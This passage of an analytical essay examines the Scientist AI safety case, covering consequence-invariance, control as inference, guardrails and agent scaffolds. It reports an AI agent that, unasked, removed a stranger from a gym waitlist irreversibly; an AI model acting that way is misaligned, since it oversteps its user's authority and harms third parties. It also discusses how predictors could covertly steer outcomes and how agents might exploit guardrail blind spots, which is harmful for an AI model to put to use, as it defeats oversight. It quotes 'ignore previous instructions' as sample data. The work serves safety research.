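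Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the policy change. Among the trajectory distributions with the true dynamics, he picks the one closest to the exact posterior in KL divergence. Uncertain futures then count at their average value, so the weights become exp(2) = 7.4 for the sure reward and exp(1) = 2.7 for the gamble. The agent now takes the sure reward 73% of the time and earns about 1.7 on average.

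*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) treats the policy as the unknown and weights each policy by the exponential of its average total reward, without needing optimality variables. If we compare just two policies, always taking the sure reward and always gambling, and start with equal weights, this weighting also gives 73% to the sure reward.

| Method | Probability of the sure reward | Average reward |
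|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 1.5 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| Dynamics held fixed | 73% | 1.7 |

Both methods give a unique distribution from the same prior, rewards and facts about the gamble, but they lead to opposite decisions. Somebody has to choose between the methods on grounds other than uniqueness.

Despite this complication, the exact posterior still responds to the swap test. If the two options exchange their consequences, the 99.7% moves to the other option. This answers a defender of the uniqueness argument who says that exact conditioning plans too badly for its posteriors to count as pursuing anything, and that the version with fixed dynamics is no longer an exact posterior. The exact posterior does pursue the big payoff, but recklessly, which is not reassuring for safety. And the two methods agree where nothing happens by chance, as in text generation, where choosing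 the next piece of text simply adds it to the text so far.

### How close the published criticism comes

No published critique of Scientist AI appears to use control as inference against the claim from uniqueness, so the argument is best read as an inference from the control-as-inference literature. Existing critics raise related concerns. For example, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises the possibility that asking how to cure cancer could produce a list of steps that includes building an agent. That concern is about what a true answer might contain, and it would apply even if many answers were acceptable.

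The forum discussion of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues came closer. One commenter asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could exert optimization pressure on the world when people use it in a very straightforward way. The driver example shows how it could. If someone tells an honest oracle to assume that the parcel arrived on time and asks how likely it is that the driver took the shortcut, the true answer is 0.308, and a driver who takes the shortcut with that probability will be on time more often. Another commenter cited decision transformers, networks that generate actions conditional on a high reward, as evidence that learning to predict agents can teach a system how to reach goals. Neither commenter drew the conclusion about uniqueness.

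In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept something close to that conclusion. They are concerned that someone might engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior "steers deployment toward harmful outcomes". Such a posterior would be just as unique as a harmless one, so they list a separate assumption that the prior and the dataset serve purely epistemic purposes.

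## The revised case: a disinterested posterior, with uniqueness as one ingredient

The assumption that the prior and the dataset serve purely epistemic purposes is one of four ingredients in the safety case that Bengio and colleagues made in 2026. The other three concern how the Predictor is trained:

- a theorem that bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor
- the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare among all those that miss the target by about the same amount
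- consequence-invariance, which roughly means that training never favors a Predictor because of what its answers bring about

The revised case is the strongest current form of the Scientist AI position, mainly because it no longer rests on uniqueness alone. It is also more modest than the 2025 proposal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". It covers only hidden goals that arise in the Predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

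### What uniqueness still does

The unique posterior, P_n, now serves as a standard of honesty. Requirement 3.34 makes it the only optimum of training. Bengio and colleagues choose P_n because it includes no separate policy about what to report, so it may be wrong if the data are poor, but not for strategic reasons.

They then write that it "is not enough to prevent implicit agency in practice", meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified. They therefore add Requirement 3.36, which forbids any training signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on the effects of predictions. Less obviously, it also rules out deploying several saved versions of a network and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best, since a version might do well by making the world easier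 to forecast.

The requirement doesn't stop the Predictor from learning about consequences. It can be penalized for misjudging what an action would lead to, but not for the consequences of its own answer.

An earlier overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explains why a disinterested target doesn't guarantee a disinterested network. A randomly initialized network has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which are unlikely to arise by chance. The exact posterior is also supposed to be disinterested. But training never quite reaches that posterior, and it might give the network a goal along the way. Uniqueness doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the posterior and not to the networks produced during training.

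### Relabeling the future

The 2025 proposal described a goal as a broken symmetry between outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues add that having a goal requires a plausible alternative to it, such as its opposite. They want each training update to be the same no matter which utility function someone might choose for the effects of the predictions.

The 2026 paper turns this idea into a formal definition. It takes a world to be a complete assignment of values to all the variables in the model, including those about the future. A relabeling, written σ, is a one-to-one rearrangement of the possible worlds that meets two conditions:

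- each world goes to a world with the same past
- each event goes to an event with the same prior probability

For example, exchanging heads and tails is a relabeling if a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow and nothing else depends on the result, but not if the coin lands heads with probability 0.7. We could instead describe the biased coin by a random number from 1 to 10, with heads for 1 to 7, and rearranging the ten numbers would be a relabeling. The paper's models similarly represent all future randomness by equally likely bits, so there are always many relabelings to choose from.

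A Predictor is consequence-invariant if relabeling a question never changes its answer:

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every relabeling σ and every question for which the relabeled version is also in the Predictor's range. In the fair coin example, it must give heads and tails the same probability. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a Predictor and its relabeled counterpart the same loss. For a whole training process, the condition is that relabeling the Predictor before and after an update leaves the probability of that update unchanged.

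The definition resembles the swap test, but a relabeling keeps the facts that the swap test changes, and exchanges only outcomes that are equally probable given those facts. It therefore can't simply exchange the driver's on-time rates of 0.2 and 0.8.

### Why the exact posterior passes

Bengio and colleagues prove that P_n is consequence-invariant (Proposition 5.3). The proof takes five lines:

1. P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy | σx, D_n)
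2. = P_0(σy | σx, σD_n)
3. = P_0(σy and σx and σD_n) / P_0(σx and σD_n)
4. = P_0(y and x and D_n) / P_0(x and D_n)
5. = P_n(y | x)

Lines 1, 3 and 5 only apply the definitions of the posterior and of conditional probability. Line 2 uses the premise that the data lie in the past, so a relabeling doesn't change them and σD_n is the same event as D_n. Line 4 uses the premise that a relabeling doesn't change prior probabilities.

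Both premises follow from the paper's definitions. The data belong to the past because the paper counts every record in the dataset, and everything that could have caused one, as past. That rule is harmless if the records are facts that somebody has already observed, but it would also cover a hoped-for outcome that somebody had entered as a record. The premise about the prior is true because the definition admits only relabelings that leave the prior unchanged. The proof uses nothing else about the prior, so the result holds for a biased prior as well as a neutral one.

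Passing the test doesn't make a Predictor accurate. One that answers 0.5 to every question is consequence-invariant, and useless.

### A walk that follows its forecasts

The paper's main example has a value z that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor forecasts the probability of a step to the right, and the forecast influences the step. If the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, the value moves right with that probability. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, much as a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure it predicts. The Predictor could thus steer the value without being wrong.

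Bengio and colleagues assume a prior that is uniform over the forecasts the Predictor might release. Consider a relabeling that mirrors the whole walk. It exchanges left and right, flips the random bits behind each step, and turns a forecast of q at one position into a forecast of 1 − q at the opposite position. The bits and the forecasts were both uniform, so the prior stays the same. A consequence-invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

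Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

In other words, its forecasts at opposite positions must add up to 1, so its forecast at 0 must be 0.5. We can check this for two Predictors, one that steers toward +3 and one that steers toward 0.

| Forecast of a step right at position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering toward +3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Steering toward 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

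The Predictor that steers toward +3 fails because its forecasts at −2 and 2 add up to 1.5 and its forecast at 0 is 0.75. A Predictor that steers toward any other fixed target except 0 also fails, because to pass it would have to pull equally toward the target's mirror image.

The Predictor that steers toward 0 passes, because the mirror leaves 0 in place. In the long run, its influence keeps the value at 0 a third of the time and within one step of 0 about 78% of the time, whereas a fair walk would wander ever farther away. The paper states this limitation. It adds that the protection depends on how many relabelings carry a target to another event that the Predictor can also be asked about, and it leaves the analysis of that dependence open.

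Uniqueness still helps here, because together with consequence-invariance it excludes more than either condition does alone. With a uniform prior over the released forecasts, the exact posterior averages over all of them and assigns probability 0.5 to a step to the right at every position. A forecast of 0.75 would add about 0.14 per question to the logarithmic penalty. So a Predictor that reached the training optimum wouldn't steer toward 0, even though consequence-invariance alone would allow it.

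Random noise can also remove a target's special position. In a variant of the example, the positions form a circle, like the hours on a clock, and a random offset after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. Rotating the circle then just relabels the positions, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them all alike and can't drive the value toward any one of them.

### A dependence on the prior

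The mirror counts as a relabeling only because the prior is uniform over the forecasts that might be released. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues consider a prior that instead puts all its probability on one set of self-fulfilling forecasts. The exact posterior then agrees with those forecasts, and by Proposition 5.3 it is still consequence-invariant. They conclude that any definition of invariance that P_n always satisfies must depend on the prior.

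Suppose the prior assigns probability 1 to the released forecasts being the ones that steer toward +3. The exact posterior then assigns probability 0.75 to a step to the right whenever the value is left of +3. If people release these forecasts, the value moves to +3 and stays close to it, which confirms every forecast. The mirror would turn these forecasts into ones that steer toward −3, which have probability zero under the prior, so the mirror no longer counts as a relabeling. The Predictor that failed the test above therefore now passes.

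This doesn't require full certainty. If the prior gave the steering forecasts a probability of 0.99 and spread the rest uniformly, the posterior forecast to the left of +3 would be 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.7475, and the mirror still wouldn't preserve the prior.

### Conditioning on a future success

Consequence-invariance does better against the planning posteriors of control as inference. Bengio and colleagues don't apply it to these posteriors, but the calculation is short. Suppose that, given the prior and the data, each of the next four steps of a walk is equally likely to go left or right. The 16 possible paths are then equally likely. Four end at +2 and four at −2, so each of these endings has probability 0.25.

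Suppose someone who wants the walk to end at +2 builds that ending into the training target by conditioning P_n on it for every question. The new target gives a first step to the right a probability of 0.75, because three of the four paths to +2 begin that way. It gives an ending at +2 probability 1 and an ending at −2 probability 0. The new target is not consequence-invariant, because the mirror exchanges these two endings, which were equally probable before the conditioning, and a consequence-invariant target would have to give them the same probability.

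In general, let S be the wanted outcome and σ a relabeling that carries it to a different event σS. P_n gives S and σS the same probability. A target that conditions on S gives S probability 1, but it can't also give σS probability 1 unless the two events are the same apart from cases of probability zero. The difference shows up as long as the Predictor's range includes questions about both S and σS.

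That last condition matters if the wanted ending is 0. The mirror leaves this ending in place, so it reveals nothing. Reversing only the first step would reveal the goal, because it turns "ends at 0" into the event that the walk ends at +2 after a first step right or at −2 after a first step left. Both events had probability 6/16 before the conditioning, but afterward "ends at 0" has probability 1 and the other event has probability 0. However, a limited set of questions might well leave out such an odd event.

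The property also allows a user to suppose a success in a question. P_n assigns probability 0.75 to a first step to the right if the walk ends at +2, and the same probability to a first step to the left if it ends at −2. The relabeling changes the supposition along with the rest of the question, so the answers match and P_n passes. A consequence-invariant Predictor can therefore supply a planning posterior on request, but it can't have a success built into all its answers while the prior stays neutral between that success and its relabeled counterparts.

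Moving the success into the prior removes the violation without changing any answers. If the prior is already certain that the walk ends at +2, the posterior gives a first step to the right a probability of 0.75, just like the target that failed. But the mirror no longer preserves the prior, because the endings at +2 and −2 now have prior probabilities of 1 and 0. Proposition 5.3 applies, and the same function from questions to answers counts as consequence-invariant.

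The paper's definition of a prior happens to exclude this one. It requires the random noise behind different events to be independent, and a prior that is certain of the ending makes the noise behind the four steps dependent. The definition doesn't exclude the near-certain prior about released forecasts, because that prior can leave the noise independent. To exclude it, Bengio and colleagues need their separate assumption that the prior is neutral.

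### From the exact posterior to a trained network

Bengio and colleagues require the training process and its objective to be consequence-invariant. They don't require this of the Predictor itself at every stage, which would be unrealistic because a trained network makes lopsided errors. In the walk, the Predictor that steers toward +3 and its mirror image, which steers toward −3, forecast equally well. Suppose a developer who profits when the value is at +3 gives the first a lower loss. Exchanging left and right would then change the losses, so the objective isn't consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues argue similarly that any objective that rewards a Predictor for bringing about some outcome violates the formal condition.

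It is less clear whether ordinary training code would satisfy the condition. The paper says the condition is hard to certify from a system's behavior, and leaves open exactly how it relates to Requirement 3.36, the ban on explicit signals. One construction it suggests trains beliefs about the past on the data, then trains forecasts to be consistent with those beliefs, without letting the second step change the beliefs. This prevents a belief about the past from gaining support because of what it would lead to in the future. The paper does not yet show that this construction meets the formal condition.

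Theorem 5.26 concerns the Predictors that such training might produce before it reaches P_n. For a given harmful event, a Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind a guardrail would raise the event's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by more than a chosen amount compared with a system that never answers. Predictors are grouped into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialization, and C a limit on the factor by which training can increase the share within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a million and C were 100, for example, the bound would be one in 10,000. The bound holds because the share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is too.

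The difficult part is showing that C and R are small, and nobody can compute either one directly. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small C, though the proof doesn't use it. Training without any signal about consequences could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident, for instance if they shared some feature that training favors for other reasons.

We can expect a small R because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

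An appendix develops the same idea geometrically. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, of which 100 matter for the harm. If the direction is random, those 100 questions will typically account for about 1% of the total squared error. By the appendix's formula, the probability that they account for 10% or more is below 10^−313.

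These numbers depend heavily on the errors being independent. A neural network uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so one mistaken tendency, such as treating warm language as safe, could affect all 10,000 approvals at once. In the extreme case where a single cause produces every error, the share of dangerous Predictors would be one in 100 instead of 10^−20,000. The authors call their chatbot figures illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that the geometric estimate weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalizes.

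This makes the size of R largely an empirical question. The paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it. Direct sampling would also be difficult for capable Predictors, the most important case, because a randomly initialized network will almost never have such a low loss. The paper suggests that methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states might help.

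### What the theorem assumes about the posterior

The theorem is about dangerous departures of Q from P_n. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that P_n is itself safe to deploy behind the guardrail, and they call this assumption guardrail adequacy. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. This rule doesn't guarantee adequacy, because many answers could each stay below the threshold and still add up to something dangerous.

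Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the system releases 100 answers, each raising the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If the increases simply add, the total is 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,100. A risk of one in a million becomes roughly 0.8%. According to the paper, anyone deploying the system in practice would have to establish how the small increases combine, and could then divide a fixed risk budget among the answers.

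More computing power wouldn't remove the need for this assumption. An appendix gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small: as Q approaches P_n, the risk of deploying Q approaches the risk of deploying P_n. This result doesn't depend on C, but it still requires guardrail adequacy.

The definition of danger is a further difficulty because it uses P_n's own probability of harm. In the earlier example of two theories that fit the data equally well, the prior alone could move that probability from 0.81 to 0.19. If the theory that predicts harm is true, a posterior probability of 0.19 will understate the danger of deploying the posterior. A prior that favored some outcome could likewise make the posterior understate the harm in that outcome, and a network that matched this posterior perfectly would then count as safe.

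## Is the conditioning event a recorded fact or a wanted outcome?

A preference can enter a posterior through the conditioning event as well as the prior, and this is where Scientist AI and control as inference first differ. Control as inference conditions on a success that nobody has observed, while Scientist AI is supposed to be trained only on what somebody has recorded. The difference lies in where the event comes from and what people do with the result, and the probabilities can be exactly the same.

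### One table, two uses

The driver's habits and the on-time rates together give four possible trips:

| Road | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Shortcut | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Each row gives a forecast, such as a probability of 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8 of arriving on time by the shortcut. The "on time" column gives the earlier posterior of 0.308 for the shortcut. A dispatcher reading yesterday's log and a driver planning tomorrow's trip can both use that posterior. For the dispatcher, the on-time arrival is a fact and the posterior doesn't affect the trip, whereas the driver only hopes to arrive on time and uses it to choose a road.

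The swap test can't distinguish the dispatcher from the driver, because it depends only on the distribution. If the roads exchange their on-time rates, the dispatcher's 0.308 falls to 0.027, just as the driver's does. A detective working out how a burglar got in would also reach a different conclusion if the back door had been locked, but isn't trying to get in. To distinguish an inference from a plan, we also have to know whether the event has been observed and whether the answer is used to choose an action.

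The second condition matters even without the first, as with the driver who compared two honest forecasts and took the faster road. Designers can control which events go into training, but that alone doesn't control how people use the answers.

### Claims go in as claims

Scientist AI's main control at training time is epistemic contextualization. Under Definition 3.22 of the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, every record in the dataset must be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with where and when. Any record that isn't clearly a factual observation is classified as a communication act by default.

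The paper's Example 3.24 is a claim from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the society made this claim, not that the claim is true. The posterior should give the claim a negligible probability of being true because it conflicts with most of the other data.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. Suppose the product is safe with probability 0.5, and the company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't. The probability that it is safe, given the company's claim, is then

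0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 = 0.54.

The claim is weak evidence because the company would probably have made it even if the product were unsafe. If the company called unsafe products safe only 5% of the time, the same claim would raise the probability that the product is safe to 0.95. This is why the records include details about the source. Entering "the product is safe" as a fact would raise the probability to 1 whatever the company's reputation, and no accident report logically compatible with that fact could then lower it.

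A network trained on labeled claims might still learn only what companies tend to say. Scientist AI therefore includes an Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that could account for a record. Under Requirement 4.6, the claim itself must be one of them. To explain the company's statement that its product is safe, the system has to assign a probability to the product being safe, and users can then ask about that probability directly.

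### Text that expresses a goal

The same treatment applies to wishes, orders and threats. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the dataset records that the page contains them, and the Predictor has no instruction to obey. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that current models acquire drives such as self-preservation partly by imitating people. Contextualization is meant to make the Predictor explain why people express such drives instead of continuing their text as they would.

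A numerical example shows the effect on actions. Suppose a software team skips its security review with probability 0.05. It launches on schedule with probability 0.6 if it skips the review and 0.3 if it doesn't. Its manager writes, "We are going to launch on schedule." Managers write this in 90% of projects that go on to launch on schedule and in 85% of those that don't, whether or not the team skips the review.

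| What the dataset contains | Launch on schedule | Team skips the review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this project | 0.315 | 0.050 |
| The manager wrote that they would launch on schedule | 0.327 | 0.051 |
| "The team launches on schedule", entered as a fact | 1 | 0.095 |

The manager's ambition hardly changes either probability. But if someone records the hoped-for launch as a fact, the probability of skipping the review nearly doubles, because skipping it helps explain an on-time launch. Every answer about the project would then shift toward whatever makes an on-time launch more likely.

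Consequence-invariance treats every record as past, so it can't detect a hoped-for outcome among them. The safety case therefore depends on contextualization to keep such outcomes out.

So far, Bengio and colleagues have published only a list of requirements for it, not a finished algorithm. They expect rare errors and don't rule out attacks on the software that sorts the records. They specify that the Predictor must not start from an existing language model. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one early demonstration may fine-tune such a model, because this is much cheaper than training from scratch. That model would already have learned from large amounts of unlabeled text. He accepts that the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply, but thinks the approach might still work.

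### True records, selected for their effect

A dataset can favor an outcome even if every record in it is true and correctly labeled. One example is the delivery log without its late trips, which was used earlier to train the road classifier. It contains 180 trips by the main road and 80 by the shortcut. Anyone who thought it was the complete record would conclude that the driver takes the shortcut 31% of the time and is never late.

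An exact posterior can sometimes correct for this. In the formal model of Bengio and colleagues, the posterior is conditioned both on the records being true and on the collection process having picked these particular ones. Someone who suspects that the late trips are missing and knows the on-time rates from elsewhere can divide 180 by 0.2 and 80 by 0.8 to recover the original 900 and 100 trips. But this works only if the prior gives deletion a non-negligible probability and other data reveal the rates.

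The paper assumes that nobody has constructed the dataset so that deploying the posterior will cause a particular effect. It considers this would be difficult, especially with contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident. It does not analyze such attacks.

They are probably right that nobody could easily filter the whole public record without leaving traces. But contextualization helps less than they suggest, because it deals with false or unproven statements, and the problem here is missing ones. Records are also often selected by success for innocent reasons. Besides language models trained on their own best responses, Russo mentions robots trained on attempts that a success detector has approved. If the Predictor learned about agents mainly from records like these, it could overestimate how often risky actions succeed.

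### Questions that suppose a success

Suppose the dataset is complete and contains only facts and properly labeled claims. A user can still ask, "Given that the team launched on schedule, did it skip the security review?" The correct answer is a probability of 0.095. If the launch is still in the future, a manager can ask about each decision in turn and follow the answers. The manager then has a plan for launching on schedule, even though all of the Predictor's answers were honest.

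Such a plan is only as good as the description of success. Lu and Bengio describe a case, reported by ABC News in Australia, in which a man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man up to third. He hadn't told the agent to remove anyone, and it couldn't undo the change when he asked. If a predictor had to suppose that he moved up the list and say how it happened, it might well give some probability to the same method, and that would be a true answer about how such things happen.

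Forbidding questions that suppose unobserved events would make the Predictor much less useful. For example, a doctor might need to know what a patient's history probably looked like if a test came back positive tomorrow. The wording of such a question doesn't show whether someone is asking out of curiosity or as part of a plan.

### Doing something and learning that somebody did it

Another way to plan, without assuming success, is to ask what each action would lead to. Unlike learning that someone took an action, deciding to take it yourself is not evidence about your circumstances. Causal models represent this decision as do(action), which sets the action from outside and leaves everything before it unchanged.

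For example, suppose one day in ten is quiet, and the driver takes the shortcut on quiet days and the main road on busy ones. On quiet days, the parcel's chance of arriving on time is 0.8 by the shortcut and 0.9 by the main road. On busy days, the chances are 0.1 and 0.2. The driver's log then shows the familiar on-time rates of 0.8 for the shortcut and 0.2 for the main road, even though the main road gives the parcel a better chance of arriving on time on either kind of day.

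| Road | On time, given that the driver took it | On time, given do(taking it) |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 |

No amount of data from this log would fill in the right-hand column, because the driver never takes the shortcut on a busy day. Those numbers have to come from other drivers, experiments or a causal model.

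Conditioning on success leads to the same mistake. The probability of the shortcut given a punctual parcel is still 0.308. A new driver who can't tell quiet days from busy ones, and who takes the shortcut with that probability, will be on time with probability 0.692 × 0.27 + 0.308 × 0.17 = 0.239, which is worse than the original 0.26. This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, because the theorem assumes that the new policy has access to whatever the old choices depended on.

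Requirement 3.28 builds the distinction into Scientist AI for one action, the release of a prediction. The Predictor must learn to answer questions of the form Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)), where Q̃(a | b) is the system's released answer to some question and q is the value it is set to. Adding this condition may change the Predictor's probabilities for future events, but not for past ones. In the example of a forecast that a bank will fail, a well-informed system's release of the forecast would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble. With do(), the Predictor must exclude that evidence and account only for how depositors would react.

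Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this with questions generated from causal models and small staged situations in which a prediction influences its own outcome. They concede that their formal language doesn't yet include do() statements, which the guardrail needs to estimate the effects of releasing an answer.

### Putting the agency in the outer code

To address the problem of planning with the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues propose that any agency should be in the surrounding code, the scaffold. They acknowledge that the whole system may then be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. Under Requirement 5.19, every selection the scaffold makes must follow explicit, audited criteria. For example, if several forecasts would each come true once released, the scaffold may choose the one with the lowest probability of harm.

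Lu and Bengio describe how this might work for a software patch. The scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes installing the patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The surrounding system compares these estimates with fixed thresholds before it allows the installation.

This is a substantial improvement over a goal hidden in a network's weights, because people can read the goal and change it. It also makes the source of a failure easier to find. But it doesn't protect against a bad goal, and if a user copies a plan by hand from the Predictor's answers, there is no scaffold code to audit. The guardrail might still block the answers, but the safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

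The scaffold also puts more pressure on the Predictor's accuracy. Suppose skipping the security review leads to a breach with probability 0.6, whether or not the launch is on schedule, while doing the review reduces this to 0.02. A scaffold that maximizes the chance of launching on schedule will skip the review, since 0.6 is higher than 0.3. If the goal is to launch on schedule without a breach, the probabilities become

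- skip the review: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- do the review: 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294

and the scaffold will do the review. But if the Predictor puts the risk of a breach after skipping the review at 0.4 instead of 0.6, skipping it appears to succeed with probability 0.36, and the scaffold chooses it. When a scaffold compares thousands of actions, the one with the highest estimate is quite likely to be one whose risk the Predictor has underestimated.

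Bengio discussed this danger with 80,000 Hours in 2026. If developers train an agent separately from its guardrail, a clever agent may find actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. He proposes using one network for both, with developers controlling the training so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. The network would also estimate its own uncertainty, so the system could reject actions whose risk estimates were too uncertain. This is a sensible response, but it relies on the estimated uncertainty being high where the network is likely to be wrong. The public formal argument also doesn't cover the agent yet.

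He would train the agent on recorded sequences of actions and results, from any source, so that it learns which actions tend to achieve which goals. He says "the policy part is about probability of actions", while the guardrail is about the probability of harm. Elsewhere in the interview he describes asking a different question, how likely an action is to achieve a goal. The probability of an action given that the goal is achieved is an outcome-conditioned posterior, and researchers have tested agents that act on it.

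### Skill and luck in the experiments

Return-conditioned policies are networks trained on recorded behavior to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward that followed. The best known is the Decision Transformer. To use one, a person enters a high reward as if it had already happened, and the agent takes the action the network predicts. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested how well this works when results depend partly on chance.

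Their simplest task has three actions, which appear equally often in the training data. One is safe and always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and only one of them ever pays 1. It does so half the time, but its losses are large enough to bring its average down to −2.5. Among the recorded cases that paid 1, two thirds therefore used the safe action and one third used the gamble. An agent that copies them earns

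2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, although it could have earned 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because one third is the exact conditional probability.

As Russo's theorem suggests, the agent receives exactly 1 more often, with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83 instead of 0.5. But this definition of success doesn't account for how much the agent loses the rest of the time. Russo warns more generally that counting every reward above some threshold as a success can speed up improvement but direct it away from the real objective.

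Paster and colleagues also used the board game Connect Four, with an opponent that plays partly at random, and the number puzzle 2048. They compared a Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the average value of actions, and with their own method, ESPER. The best possible policy would score 1 on average in each task. The scores below are each method's best, averaged over three training runs.

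| Task | Conditioned on reward | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conditioning on reward fell short of the best score in all three tasks, but it beat CQL at Connect Four, so it isn't always the worse choice. The gambling task was also designed to be unfavorable to it. Because these environments are small, they are better evidence of the kind of error to expect than of its size in a system like Scientist AI.

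ESPER still conditions on a result, but one that doesn't depend on luck. It sorts the recorded sequences into groups and trains a second network to use the group labels to help predict how the environment will respond. ESPER adjusts the groups until the labels no longer improve the predictions. It then gives every sequence the average reward of its group, and the agent conditions on that average. In the gambling task, the groups could be the three actions. The average for a gambling action then includes losses as well as wins, and only the safe action has an average of 1.

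The theorem behind this method states that, with unlimited data, an agent that conditions on a result can reliably achieve it if and only if supposing the result leaves the environment's behavior unchanged. The gamble fails this condition because it pays 1 in half of all cases, but in every case selected for having paid 1. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly conditions on a learned summary of the future, and warns that such summaries can still contain chance events that the agent can't reproduce.

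*Skill or Luck?* (2024) shows how to measure the two contributions by splitting a result into the average result, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of chance (luck). If we count a punctual parcel as 1 and a late one as 0, the driver's average in the original example is 0.26. A punctual trip by the shortcut is then 0.26 + 0.54 (skill) + 0.20 (luck), and one by the main road is 0.26 − 0.06 (skill) + 0.80 (luck). The main road made punctuality less likely than average, but 69% of the punctual trips used it, and most of their success was luck.

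This could be dangerous for an agent built on a predictor. Suppose someone asks what the software team did, given that it launched on schedule and had no breach. The probability that it skipped the review is 0.05 × 0.24 / (0.05 × 0.24 + 0.95 × 0.294), or about 0.04. That calculation includes only cases without a breach, but a team that follows the answer and skips the review has a 60% chance of one. The probability of success given do(skipping the review) avoids this error because it also takes the failures into account. It therefore matters which of Bengio's two descriptions the developers of a Scientist AI agent implement.

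### How to settle the question for a given system

Auditors could check much of this in a real system. They could sample the records marked as facts and look for forecasts, targets and promises. They could ask whether anyone had kept or removed records because of how things turned out, and compare the share of failures in the data with rates from independent sources. They could also search the log of questions asked in deployment for ones that suppose events that haven't happened, and read the scaffold's code to see whether any action depends on the answers.

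The swap test can also check the Predictor itself, provided the question holds the driver's habits fixed. We could describe a driver who takes the shortcut one day in ten, and say that the two roads exchanged their on-time rates overnight but the driver hasn't heard. An honest predictor should give the shortcut a probability of 0.1 both before and after the exchange. If punctuality had entered the training data as a fact, the answers would be closer to 0.308 before and 0.027 after. Adding "the parcel arrived on time" to the question should produce those two numbers even from an honest predictor, so testers can use this version to confirm that the predictor has interpreted the set-up correctly.

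If the answers shift without any such supposition, and the audit found no wanted outcomes among the records and no selection by success, then the preference must have come from the prior or from how the network was trained.

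## Can the prior carry a goal?

A prior can carry a goal and give exactly the same numbers as conditioning does. Conditioning the driver's habits on a punctual parcel gave the shortcut a probability of 0.308. Somebody could instead set the shortcut's prior probability to 0.308 and condition on nothing. A driver who picked a road from this prior each morning would still be on time 38.5% of the time. An auditor who searched the dataset and the questions for a desired outcome wouldn't find one.

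### Moving the reward into the prior

The posterior p(a) × exp(r(a)) / Z is itself a probability distribution over actions, so it can serve as a new prior p′(a). When evidence E arrives later,

p′(a) × P(E | a) is proportional to p(a) × P(E | a) × exp(r(a)).

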